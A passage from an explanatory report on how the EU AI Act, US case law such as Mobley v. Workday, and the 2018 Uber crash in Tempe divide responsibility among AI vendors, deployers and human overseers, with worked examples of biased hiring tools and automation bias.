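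Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. An outside body may have to assess biometric systems, but providers assess their own recruitment software. This self-assessment would not have counted as independent validation under the bank regulators' 2011 guidance.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some measures into the software, such as a stop button, and specifies others for the deployer, such as having a second person review rejected applicants. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider also has to help them stay aware of automation bias. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Article 14 mostly concerns power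 and information.

Developers often leave oversight to whoever uses their software. In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) examined 173 open-source projects in fields they associated with the Act's high-risk categories. In 45 of them, a model made decisions or gave recommendations that fed directly into decisions. Only nine of these included a human step in their code. One, a medical assistant, pauses until a health professional confirms or rejects the diagnosis. In another project, a model's output controls a car's throttle and brakes without anyone's approval.

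The other 36 projects don't necessarily break the law. The researchers acknowledge that a deployer could add human oversight when using them. The search terms also included blockchain, agriculture and drones, none of which makes a system high-risk by itself. But if a developer sells such a system for a high-risk use, it can't leave all of Article 14's requirements to its customers.

### What the deployer has to do

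Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time for each case, though the article doesn't set a workload limit. The deployer can otherwise organise the work as it likes. According to IAPP, companies often present an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. Such a chart doesn't show whether the people assigned to review the output have ever overruled it.

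Deployers must monitor the system. If they control the input data, they must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

The deployer must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum might be enough for a fault that appears immediately, but a bank should plan to keep its logs for much longer if its loan model's predictions take two years to check.

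Some deployers must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess its recruitment software, while a private supermarket chain generally wouldn't. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system and what will happen if the risks materialise.

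### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station camera with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), the deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The second check adds little if both reviewers make the same mistake, which could happen when a stranger closely resembles the person on the watchlist. The same is true when two AI systems check the same code.

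EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so a waiver could remove the second check where people need it most. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect also generally need authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours, and they can't base a decision that harms someone's legal position on the match alone.

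### What end-users owe and affected persons can demand

The Act gives end-users few duties. Under the definition quoted by VDE, a German technical association, the deployer is whoever uses a system "under its authority", excluding private, non-professional use. When a recruiter uses ranking software at work, her employer is the deployer. Her duty to review the rankings comes from her job, and her employer can discipline her for neglecting it. But the employer can't meet its own duty by naming her as the overseer without giving her the training and authority she needs.

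The Act gives affected people several rights and imposes no duties on them. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Under Article 86, a person can require the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. For a rejected job applicant, the explanation might be that the software ranked her 340th out of 900 and that recruiters read only the first 100 applications.

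Anyone can also complain to the authority that enforces the Act. But the Act doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to compensation or a new decision, so she has to rely on other laws for those.

### What changed in 2026

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

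The Omnibus left Articles 14, 16 and 26 unchanged but altered several related duties:

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Staff knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers must support it, but needn't guarantee any particular level |
| Help for a new provider | The original provider must supply documentation, known limitations and targeted technical access |
| Failure to cooperate | Original providers and suppliers can now face fines |
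| Tests for bias | Deployers can use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions |

The first change doesn't weaken Article 26, which still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent and trained. Under the conditions on bias testing, an employer can't let other parties access the sensitive data, which appears to rule out sending applicants' ethnicity to a software supplier. The employer may therefore have to run the test itself, even if the supplier has all the expertise.

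The Act also exempts many older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold even one copy of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The European Union meant this to give companies certainty, but it also gives providers a reason to release a product in November 2027 and then avoid improving it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

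### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties in three ways. It can put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It can give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, as when an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs. It can also make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.

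A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment, even if the deployer never passes it on.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This works much like the FDA's change control plans, except that for most Annex III systems no regulator approves the plan beforehand.

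When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role for the modified system only. It must still help the new provider comply, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. That exception could protect a chatbot company whose customer ignores this instruction and uses the chatbot to rank CVs, but not a company whose product was high-risk from the start.

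### A candidate-ranking tool before and after retraining

Suppose a software firm uses a vendor's AutoML service to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and licenses the tool to a supermarket chain. The firm is the provider because it sells the tool under its own name for recruitment. The chain is the deployer, its recruiters are end-users, and the applicants are affected persons.

The AutoML vendor supplies a general tool for building models, so it isn't normally the provider of the ranking system. Under Article 25(4), it must still agree in writing with the firm on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. The vendor would become the provider if it sold a ready-made system for ranking applicants under its own name.

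The firm may need a lot of help, because Narayanan found that most AutoML tools offered little meaningful control over fairness settings and that users' actions to improve fairness were often impossible to trace. As the provider, the firm remains responsible for these gaps, so it has to fill them itself or choose another vendor.

After a year, the chain retrains the tool on 12,000 of its own past applications. The firm's documentation allows this, provided that the shortlisting rates for suitable men and women differ by no more than three percentage points. In a test with 1,000 suitable applicants of each sex, the retrained tool shortlists 620 men and 540 women. The gap is eight points, probably because the tool learned from store managers who preferred men.

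If the chain goes back to the old version, it remains a deployer. If it uses the new version, it has gone beyond the firm's plan, and the tool may no longer meet the Act's requirements on data quality. The chain would then probably become the provider.

| Party | Before retraining | After retraining within the plan | After retraining outside the plan that affects compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML vendor | Supplier to the firm | Supplier to the firm | Supplier, but its duties to the chain are unclear |
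| Software firm | Provider | Provider | Not the provider of this version, but must help the chain comply |
| Supermarket chain | Deployer | Deployer | Provider and deployer |

Several points in this example are unsettled. Article 43(4) covers systems that "continue to learn", and it isn't clear that a tool retrained once a year does. The firm could also rely on the definition of substantial modification, which leaves out any change planned in the original assessment. But the law doesn't specify how precise a plan must be. A limit on the gap between men and women is fairly precise, while a sentence allowing customers to "retrain the tool as needed" sets no requirements for its performance.

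It may also be unclear who made the change. If the chain supplied the records and pressed a button, but the firm's software did the retraining on its own servers, each could claim that the other had modified the tool. If the plan hadn't mentioned retraining, the chain would have to decide whether an unplanned change had affected compliance, which would require tests that most supermarkets don't know how to run.

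The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation. Until the courts do, the firm and the chain should decide in their contract who may retrain the tool, who tests each version and who can block its release. The contract can't override the Act's definition of a provider, but it can stop the chain from becoming one by accident. The simplest arrangement is for the firm to retrain the tool and release each new version as its own product.

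### Whether people can do the overseeing

The Act assumes that a trained person with authority can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that called for this oversight and concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make faulty systems seem safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

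The EDPS gives the example of Durham, England, where police began using software in 2017 to assess whether suspects were likely to reoffend. Officers made the final decisions on custody and rehabilitation, but often followed the software's recommendation. People in this position may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to be right, or may feel unqualified to question it. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

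Recent experiments support the objection. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

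One reply is that the Act requires more than a person's presence, because people must be able to oversee the system effectively. On this reading, if trained recruiters can't detect the ranking tool's bias, the tool fails Article 14 and the firm can't lawfully sell it. This reply is good in principle, but the firm assesses its own tool and could interpret Article 14 as requiring only a warning about automation bias and an override button.

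Defenders can also point out that the Act requires more than oversight. The firm has to control the quality of its data and test the tool's accuracy, whether or not a recruiter would notice a fault. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to policies that depend mainly on a human check. A person may also still be useful after a decision, even if she is poor at spotting bias across hundreds of applications. If a rejected applicant tells her that the software misread a foreign qualification, she can correct the error.

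A third reply is that better working methods can improve oversight. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes. This gain is small compared with the influence of the biased recommendations. The participants weren't filling real jobs, and recruiters who have to work with the people they hire might take more care. But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did no better at resisting a discriminatory system, so experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

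Green proposed putting the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public could then review the plan. A provider could adopt part of this under the existing Act. The software firm might give recruiters 500 rankings that include 40 known errors. If they corrected only 12, they would have missed 70 per cent of the errors, and the firm would know it had to improve the tool or the way recruiters use it before relying on them to catch mistakes.

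### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a different test from the AI Act. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but in most of these cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

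In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty under Article 22 of the GDPR to explain it.

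The same reasoning could apply to the ranking tool. If recruiters never look beyond the first 100 of 900 applicants, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 800, even though a person makes the final choice. The ruling doesn't specify how heavily someone must rely on a score before it counts as the decision. The software firm also might not answer for the ranking as SCHUFA did for its scores. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, whereas the firm may be processing applicants' data only on the chain's instructions. If so, the main duties would fall on the chain.

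### Who pays for the harm

A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The fines go to public authorities, not to the people harmed.

A new Product Liability Directive does provide for compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. A manufacturer that controls the software's updates can also be liable for faults that appear after release. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into use counts as a manufacturer too. A hospital that retrained an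 X-ray tool without its maker's involvement could therefore be liable to a patient if the tool then missed their collapsed lung.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act's oversight requirements might support that presumption. But the Act's rules for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028, so until then patients will have to rely on breaches of other rules.

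The directive does little for rejected job applicants. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but discrimination or lost salary alone doesn't give rise to a claim. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped them more by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of the harm it had in mind. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

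An applicant whom the retrained tool ranked low because she is a woman would therefore probably sue the supermarket chain under equality law. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the chain has to prove that it didn't discriminate. Those facts are hard to get from a rejection email alone, so the explanation under Article 86 and the chain's logs are valuable to her. She may also have a claim under the GDPR if the chain processed her data unlawfully. If she wins, the chain can try to recover the money from the software firm under their contract, but its case will be weak if it retrained the tool itself.

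## Mobley v. Workday: whether a software vendor answers for hiring decisions

In the US, a job applicant who thinks software rejected her unfairly can sue the employer, but the employer may know little about how the software works. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in San Francisco, tests whether she can also sue the company that made the software. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company whose software many employers use to receive and sort job applications. The court has let his main claims go ahead, but it hasn't decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

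### What Mobley alleges

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised Mobley's account in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday, and all of them rejected him. The requirements for one job, at Hewlett Packard, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

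Mobley claims that Workday's tools learned from biased data and that they could infer his race and age from details such as his college and his graduation year, 1995. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he argues that people with depression tend to do worse on such tests.

These are still allegations. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would plausibly support a claim. Mobley's hundred rejections met that standard, but they don't prove bias. An applicant with an independent 2 per cent chance of an interview from each application would get no interviews from 100 applications about 13 per cent of the time. Among thousands of people who applied that often, many would have a record like Mobley's even if no software discriminated.

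The time of the rejection, 1:50 a.m., suggests that software sent it but does not show whose rule the software applied. The employer might have told the system to reject anyone who lacked a particular qualification. Who set the rule matters a great deal to whether Workday is liable.

### What the tools do

The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an applicant's CV, compares them, and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants recruiters might consider for a new vacancy.

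Workday says each customer decides whether to switch these features on and how to configure them. It also says most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said customers keep full control of hiring and the tools are designed for human oversight. Mobley points to Workday's website, where the company promised faster hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

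Both descriptions could be accurate for different customers. One employer might show the rating beside each name and have recruiters read every application, while another might tell recruiters to open only those rated "strong".

### How a vendor could count as an employer

Mobley relies on three federal laws against workplace discrimination based on race, age, disability and other traits. The laws bind employers and employment agencies, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was just a software vendor, not an employer or an employment agency.

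The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. One weakness was that it didn't specify whether the screening applied employers' criteria, Workday's algorithms or both, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Mobley amended the complaint, and Lin ruled on the new version on 12 July 2024.

Lin first had to decide whether the word "agent" makes agents themselves liable or only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Workday argued for the second reading, citing a 1993 appeals court ruling that individual supervisors can't be sued as agents. Lin held that the wording covers agents themselves. She reasoned that the 1993 ruling protected individual employees with limited means whom their employers already controlled closely, and that Workday wasn't in that position.

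On this reading, an outside company becomes liable as an agent when an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting candidates. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

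Lin also refused to treat software differently from a person doing the same work. In an earlier case, a company that administered retirement benefits was liable for using tables that led to lower payments for women. Lin wrote that under Workday's argument, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program to do the same calculations.

The outcome may therefore depend on whether Workday's software evaluates applicants or only applies the employer's rules. An employer's licence requirement and a "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match could lead to the same rejection email, but on this reasoning only the rating could make Workday liable.

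Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling its customers. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about this, so without agent liability it seemed nobody would be liable. This responsibility gap comes from how people interpret a law, so people can close it, as Johnson argued in her reply to Matthias. The example is less persuasive for unintentional discrimination, because an employer can be liable for that without knowing how its software works.

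### The claims that survived

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency. An agency finds workers for employers, and screening people who had already applied was not enough to make Workday one. Mobley had found the vacancies himself and encountered Workday only when he applied.

She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Knowing that the tools had a harmful effect would not be enough to establish intent. Mobley could try to revive these claims if evidence of intent emerged.

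That left disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The applicant has to identify the practice and show that it caused the disparity, but doesn't have to prove intent. The defendant can try to justify the practice, for example by showing that it measures something the job requires.

Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. This answers a charge of intentional discrimination better than one of disparate impact. A tool that marks down gaps in employment might have no data on who has a disability and still reject more people who took time off for medical treatment. In June 2026, Lin let another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a claim of this kind.

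### Thousands of applicants in one case

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group case that people must choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

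Workday replied that it doesn't make recommendations, and that its AI can't reject anyone unless the employer participates in some way. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without making it alone. A "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, though she left open whether "good" or "fair" would. The group excludes people whom the system screened only by the employer's own criteria.

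Workday also argued that the applicants were too different to share a case, because some were unqualified and others had received interviews. Lin held that they shared a central question, whether the system disadvantaged people over forty. Unqualified applicants might not be entitled to compensation, but they could still ask the court to stop a practice that made them compete on unequal terms.

This ruling mainly let the plaintiffs notify other people who might join the case. It applied a low standard of proof, and Workday could challenge the group again after both sides had exchanged evidence. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin wrote that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from learning about the case. More than 15,000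 people have joined it.

### Where the case stands

Workday also argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two appeals courts elsewhere in the country had agreed, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. A later appeal could still remove the age claim without settling whether the software is fair.

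In September, the applicants asked Lin to certify classes, which can cover people who haven't actively joined, for alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argue that individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because of their cost and complexity (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing on the classes is set for March 2027, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026).

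The two sides disagree about how much the tools vary. The applicants say the same screening logic runs across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers who defend companies. Workday says two companies built the three features, trained them on different data and left customers to configure them. Workday's argument has some force, because a combined average could show no effect if a tool marked older applicants down at one employer and up at another. But if most customers use similar settings, one analysis could be enough to test for an effect at many of them.

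The classes could also fail because of the applicants' lawyers. In January 2026, Lin questioned whether the lawyers could handle a class action and said evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

The applicants will also lack some of the most useful evidence. Workday says it tests its products rigorously for bias, but in 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the testing data the applicants had requested. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* reports that Workday did have to produce certain workforce records, which might show what it knew about disparities. The ruling may encourage companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. That would protect candid internal work but make it harder for outsiders to check public claims of fairness.

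### What the recruiter never sees

Workday emphasizes human oversight, but a recruiter can correct a rating only if she looks at the application. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a retailer that uses a matching tool, and the recruiter reads only the applications rated "strong" or "good". She interviews one in ten of those applicants, whatever their age.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
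| Rated "strong" or "good" | 240 (40%) | 100 (25%) |
| Interviewed | 24 | 10 |
| Share of all applicants interviewed | 4% | 2.5% |

The recruiter treated both groups equally, yet younger applicants were 60 per cent more likely to get an interview. Her review can catch an unsuitable applicant whom the tool rated highly, but it can't help any of the 660 people the tool rated lower. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she has power over the applications in front of her but no information about the rest.

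She could read a random sample of the lower-rated applications, as in the code-review example. She might find mistakes, but she probably couldn't tell whether the tool makes more of them about older people. To find that out, the retailer would have to compare ratings by age across many vacancies, as the per-group gate does in the fraud example. Even then, a difference might reflect the applicants' qualifications, so someone would have to investigate the cause.

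Many employers don't ask applicants their age. Lin suggested using graduation year or work experience to identify likely members of the age collective, and an employer could use the same details to run its own rough check.

### What changes for each party

Even if the agent theory succeeds, the applicants still have to prove that Workday's tools caused a disparity, and Workday can defend the tools.

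| Party | If the agent theory succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Can face federal claims for discrimination caused by its tools | Avoids these federal claims, but may still face claims under state law |
| Employer | Remains liable for its own hiring | Remains liable, and is the main target of federal claims |
| Recruiter | Answers mainly to her employer | Answers mainly to her employer |
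| Applicant | Could challenge a tool used by many employers in one case | Would usually have to sue employers separately |

The employer is liable either way because outsourcing hiring doesn't exempt it from discrimination law. A bank likewise has to validate a model it buys. The recruiter is unlikely to be personally liable under the federal race and age laws, given the 1993 ruling on supervisors, but her employer could discipline her for ignoring an obvious fault.

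Applicants have the most to gain from the agent theory, since they can't see the model or where someone might have checked it. Experts cited by CNA think such lawsuits are rare partly because many people don't know when employers use AI. Applicants may also get less help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can still rely on disparate impact.

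Liability would give vendors a reason to test their tools across many customers, which no single employer can do. But it could also push vendors to make their products more like the spreadsheet in Lin's example, by removing their own ratings and having each employer write the screening rules. That would reduce the vendor's legal risk but might not make the rules fairer, because a small employer may lack the applicants and expertise needed to test them.

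### Moving the cost by contract

A vendor and an employer can agree on who bears the cost of a claim. The vendor might require the employer to cover the vendor's losses, or cap its own liability at a year's fees, as vendors of bank models do. Under such a cap, an employer that pays $200,000 a year in fees and settles a discrimination claim for $3 million would bear at least $2.8 million of it, even if the vendor's model caused the whole problem.

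These terms don't bind the applicant, who never signed the contract. If the agent theory succeeds, she could sue the vendor. The vendor could then try to recover any damages it paid from the employer, which might end up paying for a fault it couldn't have found. Small employers have little power to negotiate better terms.

Contracts can also determine whether anyone looks for a fault. Workday's contracts bar it from accessing applicants' confidential data except under a court order. This protects privacy, but it may also keep Workday, which understands the model, from seeing its results, leaving them with employers that don't understand it. Workday has confirmed that it can identify an applicant's rating if the customer consents. A better contract would allow regular tests for differences between groups, require the vendor to share the results, and specify who must switch off the tool if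 those results are bad.

### State laws that assign duties in advance

The plaintiff in *Mobley* is asking a court to apply laws written for employers to a vendor, years after the rejections. The EU AI Act instead gives providers and deployers separate duties that apply before anyone is harmed, and some US states have tried something similar.

As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's risks and limits. Deployers had to assess its impact, tell people they were using it, and give those it rejected reasons and a chance to appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties, so a rejected applicant couldn't have sued under the law. Legislators later postponed its start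 from February to June 2026 and considered a narrower replacement, so the rules that apply to employers may differ from these.

California rules in force since October 2025 clarify that the state's existing discrimination law covers automated employment decisions, and that an employer's agents can include companies that screen applicants on the employer's behalf. Employers must keep the related records for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of such testing, can also count in a discrimination case. A company that wants credit for its tests may therefore have to disclose them, since courts generally don't let a party rely on evidence while withholding it as privileged.

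On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law in *Mobley* because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin replied that an agent is directly liable for its own actions on an employer's behalf. She relied on a 2023 decision by California's Supreme Court, so the state claims might survive even if a higher court rejected her reading of federal law. They could also help applicants who live outside California.

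In September 2026, California also banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide to fire someone. The ban protects employees, but not applicants such as Mobley. It also does not prevent rubber-stamping, since a manager who approves a ranked list of dismissals without studying it has still taken part in each decision.

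## Two fatal crashes: dividing blame between driver and company

*Mobley* hasn't yet settled how a software company and its customers share responsibility for a bad result. Courts and investigators have gone further with cars. In two fatal crashes in the US, a person was supposed to watch the road while software that relied partly on machine learning did much of the driving. In both, the person was looking at a phone or looking for one. Investigators, prosecutors and a jury then had to decide how to divide responsibility between that person and the company that built the system.

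### The last six seconds in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. KPBS (2019) identifies her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. An Uber employee, whom the company called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

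The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the US but doesn't decide who is legally at fault. The table summarises the car's data, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
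| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency detected, braking suppressed |
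| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm and plan to slow gradually |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

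Uber had limited emergency braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After detecting an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. No alarm sounded to alert the operator when this second began. The software could then brake with up to about three-quarters of the car's maximum force on that road, but only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

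The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but outside tests of Volvo's system also suggested that it could have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

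### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two people. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her who might notice a hazard or tell her to put down her phone.

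The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

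Uber could have discovered this habit, because the camera recorded every trip. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a problem. In the eleven months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. Because they checked so rarely, they probably missed others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance.

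Arizona also relied on the operator. An order issued that month required companies to declare in writing that they met certain safety and legal requirements, but only if they tested cars with nobody inside. The presence of a person made other checks seem less necessary, which is one of the dangers Ben Green identified in policies on human oversight.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

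When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also solved the radar problem, so Volvo's braking system stayed on. Uber tested these cars at no more than 25 mph, which made some of the changes easier. Still, it made them within nine months, which suggests that it could have had better safeguards before the crash.

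### A moral crumple zone with a guilty driver

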